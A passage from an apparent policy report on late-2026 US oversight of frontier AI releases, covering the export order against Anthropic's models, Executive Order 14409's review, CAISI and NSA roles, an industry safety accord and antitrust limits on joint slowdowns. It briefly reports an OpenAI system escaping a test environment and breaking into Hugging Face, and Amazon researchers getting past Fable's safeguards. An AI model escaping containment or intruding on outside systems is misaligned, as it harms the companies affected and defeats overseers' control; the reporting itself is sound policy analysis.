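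Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, adding that the government had evaluated the risks itself. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. But *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes a late-June post by Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, saying that CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the episode. The two statements are hard to reconcile, although CAISI might have assessed the models before the stoppage. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so they already knew something about them when Amazon called. They have not published an evaluation that would show what they knew on 12 June.

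### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already suing the administration when the order arrived. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Amodei until the 27th to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

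Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. These dates come from a later court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises. Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

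Hegseth made the two designations under different laws, and Anthropic's challenges to them had opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority accepted that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

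Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November, while the request was still pending, that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Sacks denied that this quarrel had anything to do with the June order. Ball wrote that he couldn't tell whether he was seeing "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Officials' treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against a grudge, since they also restricted GPT-5.6 once they judged it comparable to Mythos. They sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order, but OpenAI agreed to what officials asked and Anthropic did not. The quarrel may still have made officials readier to see Amodei's request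 for more time as stubbornness.

### Why other developers took notice

Developers deciding whether to refuse a request now have Anthropic's case as an example of what officials might do next. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable and imposed the order on the same day. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order.

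Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the risk of another shutdown could hinder that sale, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). OpenAI was working towards its own share sale. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that if the restriction proved more than temporary, it was "not great news for U.S. tech firms", according to *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (Axios, 2026).

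Developers also had little guidance on when officials would act. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market fell below the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. Officials published no test for whether a model met that bar, so a cautious developer has reason to agree even to requests that officials would never have enforced. The Pentagon case adds to the pressure to agree. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the September ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

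Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might also discourage AI developers from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic had let officials test Fable before the launch, and Amazon had reported a weakness it found, yet the outcome was a shutdown. So far, though, Anthropic has promised officials more access and reporting. It has a strong incentive to keep that promise, since Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if it doesn't.

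## How does the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 work?

Kessler urged companies to follow the process in section 3 of Executive Order 14409. Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, giving the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary procedure for developers to show officials their strongest models early. The White House says the procedure was ready on time but has not published it, so outsiders have to rely on the text of the order and on what people briefed on the rest have told reporters.

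### What section 3 says

The first clause calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the text the White House published, the NSA director determines whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored. The clause covers only hacking ability, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers.

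Developers cannot opt out of the designation. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." But the NSA needs to run a model to test it, so a developer that withheld its model could probably avoid the label until launch. The order also imposes no duty on developers whose models receive the label.

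Under the second clause, a developer may choose to ask officials whether a model still in development would count as covered. It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It may also "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners that get the model early. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and an earlier section of the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get this kind of help. The order does not specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree about a partner, and the same uncertainty surrounded OpenAI's customer list in June.

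The last clause rules out reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, but it applies only to "this section". Elsewhere, the order preserves every power that agencies already hold by law. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Anthropic's models under export rules ten days later without contradicting the order. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced into the "voluntary" review would need some other legal ground to sue.

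### When the 30 days run

Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary government review of a model up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters counted the government as the first trusted partner. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, since that period ends when the next partners get the model. Many accounts instead count the 30 days back from public release. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote on the day of the signing that the government would vet systems "for up to a month before their public release".

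Suppose a developer gives the government a model on day 0, the government uses its full 30 days, and trusted partners then have exclusive access for 13 days, as OpenAI's first customers did with GPT-5.6.

| Day | Under the order's text | Under the common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The government gets the model | The government gets the model |
| 17 | The government is still testing | Trusted partners get the model |
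| 30 | Trusted partners get the model | The public gets the model |
| 43 | The public gets the model | |

The gap could be much larger than 13 days, since the order puts no limit on the partner stage. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to partners in April and never moved on to general sale. The wait could also be shorter, since 30 days is a maximum and officials might finish in a week. If a developer handed over an early version and kept testing it during the government's review, the review might not delay the release at all. But at a meeting in August, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, Axios reported. A nearly finished model is closer to what the public will get, but it leaves the developer with less of its own work to do during the 30 days.

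The order does not cover a developer that plans to release a model to the public without first giving it to partners, although the 30 days would then presumably end at launch. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) adds that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens when time runs out. Because the review is voluntary, a developer could lawfully release its model on day 31 even if officials had not finished.

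### The draft that Trump would not sign

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on Thursday 21 May. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked text, which is nearly identical to the final one. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days, also counted back from release to other trusted partners. On the sample timeline, the public would have received the model on day 103. Gold and Holmes report in *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I.* that some of the companies involved preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, which would have moved public release to day 27.

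A long review window would also have strained the reviewers. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every review took the maximum time, officials would have been reviewing about six models at once under the draft and about two under the signed order.

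The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft the day before the ceremony and cancelled it about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to put America's lead over China at risk. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that David Sacks had telephoned Trump to object, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models, had done the same. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Earlier that week he had attended briefings on the order and reportedly said he would not oppose it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support.

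Some sources in Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gave another reason for the postponement, that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Both reasons may be true, but a scheduling problem would not explain why the government's window shrank by two-thirds before Trump signed. That cut is consistent with Sacks's complaint about delay.

By contrast, the ban on licensing was already in the May draft, word for word, so it was not a concession to Sacks. It probably had more to do with an earlier quarrel inside the White House. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government would approve models much as it approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, responded publicly that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

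The lobbying firm BGR found one notable change from the draft besides the shorter window. The draft had officials consult the director of NIST, while the signed order has them consult the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, "through" that director. This gave Lutnick a formal role in the process three weeks before he told Sam Altman to hold back GPT-5.6. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at BGR, wrote that Sacks had perhaps succeeded in delaying the order but had lost the larger fight.

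Trump signed the revised order in private. He had also faced pressure from supporters who wanted more oversight. In the week of the cancelled ceremony, more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to have powerful models tested and approved before release.

### The agreements that came first

Developers had been giving the government early access to models for almost two years by then. On 29 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes agreements that covered access to new models, joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements, which the institute would give in collaboration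 with its British counterpart.

CAISI renegotiated those two agreements under the Trump administration and announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST explained that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses requests. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

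Gold reports in *'It feels like early COVID'* that CAISI deleted the announcement a few days later at the White House's request, because officials thought it would conflict with the order Trump was about to sign. The testing continued, and CAISI examined both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that summer.

Frazier and Rozenshtein saw the planned order as an extension of these agreements with a coordinating role added. That description fits early access, but the agreements contain no secret threshold, and the published descriptions give CAISI no say over which customers get a model first. Officials also wanted a different kind of testing. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official who had seen the May draft said earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained to officials what a model was likely to do. According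 to the former official, the government now felt ready to say "just give us your tool" and work out the rest itself.

### A framework that few people have read

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that the administration was talking to many more companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three that had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies. Semafor reported that day that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details. Both reports may be true if the three companies that commented had seen a draft but not the finished text.

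The White House did not let those at the meeting keep, scan or photograph the document, and they have since relied largely on memory, sources told Axios in September. The companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

People briefed on the meetings gave Axios an outline of the contents:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model, meaning one whose weights stay with its developer, that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks.
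- During the 30-day review, only some employees may use the model. It has to sit in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who gets access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single office runs it.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models, whose weights anyone can download, once their developers have released them.

Nobody has clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model. The outline also goes beyond the order, since "national security risks" could include biology or chemistry, while the order mentions only cyber capabilities. The classified benchmark may make these terms more precise for companies that officials choose to tell about it.

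The exclusion of open models is harder to reconcile with the review's purpose. An early look would seem to matter most for open models, since nobody can recall published weights. But the administration has a competing aim. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in Las Vegas in August that he wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). A month of government testing before each release would not help achieve that aim.

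The August meeting also produced nothing on public reporting of accidents. The omission drew attention because in July an OpenAI system had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, sources said the framework still did not specify how a developer should approach the government or who would review its model.

Officials have said little about why the framework is secret. The order makes the benchmark classified, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. The White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There could be good reasons to withhold parts of the text, such as the security arrangements for storing an unreleased model, but the White House has not given any. The secrecy could also discourage firms that officials have not briefed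 from opting in, a concern that Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) found in the industry. At the same meeting, officials told companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

The administration had still not released the framework's text by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown on that date, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

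### What the NSA wants

The NSA's interest in new models goes beyond deciding which ones are dangerous. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in late August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He said many conversations with frontier developers were under way, but did not say which companies were involved or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a model over the internet like any other customer, running a copy on government machines, or having a model probe classified networks for weaknesses.

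The NSA has already been testing Mythos on the defences of US military networks and assessing how well it finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One. A separate national security directive from June required defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

The NSA reviews a model to learn whether it could help America's enemies, but as a spy agency it would also benefit from being among the first to use a tool that finds flaws nobody else knows about, up to 30 days before the defenders of hospitals and banks get it. The order partly accounts for this problem by attaching requirements on "use" to the access. Those requirements belong in the unpublished framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may use a model for its own operations during the review.

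The NSA may also have gone beyond its role under the order. Section 3 lets the NSA director designate a model but gives no power to slow one down. On 6 December, amid alarm over the security of encryption, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described an NSA effort that was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

### A testing centre with less say

Before Trump signed the order, CAISI and the NSA were rivals to run the review. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI, its own centre, to keep the lead on testing, but the intelligence agencies wanted the job too, and plans leaked in May appeared to favour them (Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026)). Kahn pointed out that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have the classified information or advanced hacking expertise that the security agencies have. But some people told Gold that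 only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. However, CAISI is very small, with about 30 people and less than $15 million a year, and its British counterpart has about three times the staff.

The order gave the classified benchmark and the designation to the NSA and named NIST, CAISI's parent body, among those to be consulted. According to NIST, CAISI kept the unclassified evaluations and the voluntary agreements and remained industry's main contact in government. Its remit covers biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, and it also assesses Chinese models. This division is workable in principle, since a developer might start with CAISI and deal with the NSA only if its model looked strong enough at hacking.

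CAISI's actual position was weaker over the summer. Gold reported that the White House told it to step back, stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies. In June, officials also had it pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the news reports (Budd (2026)). In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Lutnick why the White House had removed two of the centre's leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Fall (Khanna (2026)).

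The pause was partial. CAISI kept testing American models and later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to its findings.

CAISI became CAISSI, the centre's third name, after Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. The centre's work did not obviously change with the name. It has since asked for public comments, until February 2027, on draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

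A change in who directs the centre's staff could matter more. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Under the order, the centre's advice reaches the review through NIST and the Commerce Secretary. Reporting informally to the White House would bypass both and put the people who test the models closer to the officials who ask companies to delay releases.

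## How have developers dealt with government review since August 2026?

Google and Anthropic have held back powerful models since the White House finished its framework on 1 August, and both presented this as their own choice. Six companies signed an accord with Trump on how they supervise their models, but none of its deadlines concerns release dates.

### Google's staged release

Google announced its flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, at the end of September. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts could use it at first because Google wanted to keep it away from hackers. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukçuoğlu, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Paying API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's top consumer plan, would get access next.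 Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google gave no date for general availability.

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in much the same way in June, but said the government had asked it to. Google gave a different reason for staging its release. By then, however, developers knew what had happened to GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, and a company that expects a request can stage its release before the government asks.

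Google also said that it was voluntarily giving the US government early access to the model. It may have done so under Google DeepMind's May agreement to let CAISI test its models, or under the June executive order, which offers a separate review of up to 30 days. It is unclear from the phrase "early access" which route Google used, how long officials had the model, or whether they finished testing before the first outside users got it.

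People outside Google and the government also tested the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent testing, including on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. On 13 October, about two weeks after the announcement, Google published a post by Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), on its approach to safety and security.

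OpenAI's GPT-6 family, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Meta's Muse Wonder also came out between August and early December. It is hard to tell from a launch alone what officials did beforehand, because the June order does not require developers to announce that they took part in the review. A company could go through the full 30 days, or decline to take part, without its customers finding out.

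### An accord without release dates

On 29 September, Trump and AI industry leaders met at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. The six companies that signed were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services, did not sign, and neither did the Chinese developers of open models.

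The accord commits companies to technical controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that it leaves room for federal legislation later. A company that breaks a "morally binding" promise may be embarrassed, but the accord gives officials no penalty to impose.

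A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has the job of putting the accord into practice. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that will end in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report is to cover three areas:

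- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses;
- control of models and accountability for them.

This remit is wider than that of the June order, which covers only hacking ability. David Sacks, who opposed the first draft of that order, co-leads the council that will write the report.

Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton knows this model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees such a body for stockbrokers. But federal law requires most brokers to join that body, which can fine or expel them. An AI equivalent would have no such power over a developer that stayed out, unless Congress provided it.

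The September accord set no dates. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Give some of its own staff the job of watching over model safety | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
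| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | January 2027 |

None of these steps governs when a company may release a model. A developer could hire its auditor on 31 December and launch a new model the same day, because the auditors have no deadline. The board meeting is only an aim. Michael Kratsios, whose office was one of the two that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, attended the December meeting, so the administration could have raised release dates there.

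The steps could still affect releases indirectly. An auditor might find a weakness that persuades a company to wait, and a board can postpone a launch on its own authority. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report saying that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems fair, since anyone can now check on a given day whether a company has hired an auditor.

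Promises like these may also bind companies more tightly than the accord's wording suggests. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the law firm WilmerHale expects the new majorities to ask how developers test their models before release and to question CAISSI's capacity and independence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Officials with subpoena power could demand an explanation from a developer that promised an audit and then skipped it.

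### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay announcing that the company had slowed down at several points. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes the essay's passage on a six-week delay, which concerns pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports a delay to training, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to a release. Anthropic separately paused the release of new models and did not say for how long.

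| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While testing continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |

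The delay to training does not affect the models Anthropic already sells, so customers will notice it only if it makes the next generation arrive later. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted to hold the company to a "higher standard of safety". Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that build and run its most advanced models. Better protection against theft of the model weights is most useful if it is in place before a stronger model exists.

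Amodei wrote that Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. But the company has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, who have "employee-like access" to its models and so may be able to judge whether its progress is real. Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to help train later ones.

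*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported the November release pause. The pause has the most in common with the events of June, because Anthropic acted on a concern much like the one officials had raised then. Amodei wrote that the company's classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In June, officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn because Amazon's researchers had got past its safeguards, and Anthropic defended those safeguards as the strongest it had ever applied. Anthropic's two positions are compatible, since a filter that is good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one.

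Neither Johnson nor Rojas mentions a request from officials, so Anthropic probably acted on its own, although the government could have been involved privately. To get the June order lifted, Anthropic had promised to work with the government on release protocols for future models, so some consultation would be normal. The limit on internal use also resembles a term of the unpublished framework that lets only some employees use a model during the 30-day review. But Amodei presented the limit as Anthropic's decision, and no published evidence links it to a review.

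Anthropic also had a political reason to announce the delays. Amodei presented them alongside a proposal for federal legislation and called the company's actions "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework". He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a safer practice and its rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic would have started training in November, but the delay is more believable because rivals can use the six weeks to catch up.

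Anthropic had made similar choices before. *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended the company's record by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese control. The four months probably run from the start of internal use, not from the April announcement, because Fable 5, the first comparably strong model that ordinary customers could buy, came out three and a half months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

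### What developers want from government

Anthropic wants the government to have more power over releases than officials have claimed under the June order. In June its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that state transparency laws, which the company had supported in California, New York and Illinois, were no longer enough. He proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. A model would have to pass technical tests before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that if a model fell short of high safety standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed".

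Two days after that article appeared on 10 June, the Commerce Department in effect reversed the release of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic could object without contradicting itself, because Amodei had asked for a law with tests and standards that developers would know beforehand, and Commerce had published no standard for Fable 5 to meet.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law:

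- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems;
- measures to pace the development of frontier AI.

Johnson reports that Amodei saw two ways for the government to set the pace of AI development. It could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or block the training and release of new models until suitable safeguards exist. Amodei preferred the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He suggested that Congress could let CAISSI decide when a pause is warranted. This would give legal force to the findings of a small office that can now only advise. It would also let the government intervene before a model exists, months earlier in the process than it did in June.

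Amodei wrote that a general halt to AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

OpenAI has accepted temporary limits like those on GPT-5.6, but not as a lasting practice. This position is compatible with a standing review, but hard to reconcile with officials approving customers one by one. Google's handling of Gemini 4 Argon suggests a similar view, since officials see the model early and the company decides who gets it next.

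Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg both opposed the draft executive order in May, but SpaceX and Meta signed the accord in September. The two men may not have changed their minds, because the accord lets each company decide when to release its models.

Developers of open models have little to resist for now, since the framework doesn't apply to their models after release. That could change. According to Daws, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, listed the security of open-weight models among his priorities for Clayton's task force.

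### When companies slow down together

Anthropic announced its November delays alone. An agreement among developers to wait would raise problems under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that jointly hold back new products deprive customers of them, even if they do it for safety. A company that slows down by itself has made no agreement, even if it says publicly that it hopes its rivals will follow.

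Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business on 18 September, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. To win, the subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something. Executives do not make an agreement merely by expressing similar opinions, although a court may treat their statements as evidence of a private deal.

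Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of safety work. Anthropic drafted a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google without any company having to reduce its sales. If the same companies agreed on how long to delay their next models, their customers would have a much stronger complaint.

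A waiver from the administration might not be enough, because private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust cases. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by arguing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The companies had not obtained immunity through the process Congress had set. Reliable protection for a joint slowdown would therefore have to come from a statute. Congress has provided such protection before, including for voluntary agreements that officials supervise under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

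A government request avoids much of this difficulty because officials can ask each developer separately to wait, so no company has to agree on anything with a rival. The accord's six signatories did adopt their December deadlines together, but those deadlines concern auditors and internal controls, which makes them much safer under antitrust law than a shared release date would be.

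## Which laws could back a request or an order?

Officials do not need a statute to ask a company for something, as the White House did when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Such a request has force because of what the government could do next. A developer gains little by refusing a delay that officials could lawfully order anyway, and can refuse more easily if they lack that power.

In June, the government used export controls against Anthropic. Congress wrote the export control law mainly for goods and know-how that cross a border, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a person typing a question into a chatbot.

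### What Commerce relied on

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch broad authority over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the know-how needed to develop, make or use something. Exporters normally check a public list to see whether an item needs a licence for a given destination. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added model weights to that list, but Trump's Commerce Department announced four months later that it would rescind the rule.

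An is-informed letter lets BIS require a licence without changing the list. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a wider restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters concerned particular customers, whereas the June letter covered every foreign national. It applied to sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026).

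Lutnick cited a provision on emerging technology and a rule on foreign military intelligence. The emerging-technology provision, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows "interim controls", such as "informing a person that a license is required for export". That fits the June letter well. But the provision applies only to technology that the government has already identified as essential to national security. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments all take part in identifying such technology, and the process must include a public comment period.

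The letter went out three days after the models' launch, so nobody could have completed that process for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 themselves. Commerce might argue that it had identified AI as a category earlier. In November 2018, BIS asked for comments on a list of candidate technologies that included machine learning, but a request for comments is not a decision to control a technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members asked Lutnick on what basis he could bypass the process if Commerce had not followed it. Kessler later testified that is-informed letters need no interagency sign-off. That may be true of such letters in general, but section 4817 has its own interagency requirement.

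The military-intelligence rule avoids this problem because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can invoke it at once. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in a short list of countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick named this risk in his letter. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking skills gave the concern some factual basis.

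The rule is much narrower than the letter. To apply it to a customer such as a nurse in Ottawa, who does not work for Russian military intelligence, Commerce would have to argue that any foreign customer might pass access on to such a service, or that a spy could pose as a nurse. That argument has some merit, because users can disguise where they are and Anthropic could not reliably check their nationality. But it would turn a rule about specific exports into a worldwide one, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for that. Under the rule, BIS must also review licence applications with "a presumption of denial", so even harmless customers might have been refused.

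With either provision, Commerce also has to show that Anthropic exports something when a customer uses its model.

### One prompt from Ohio

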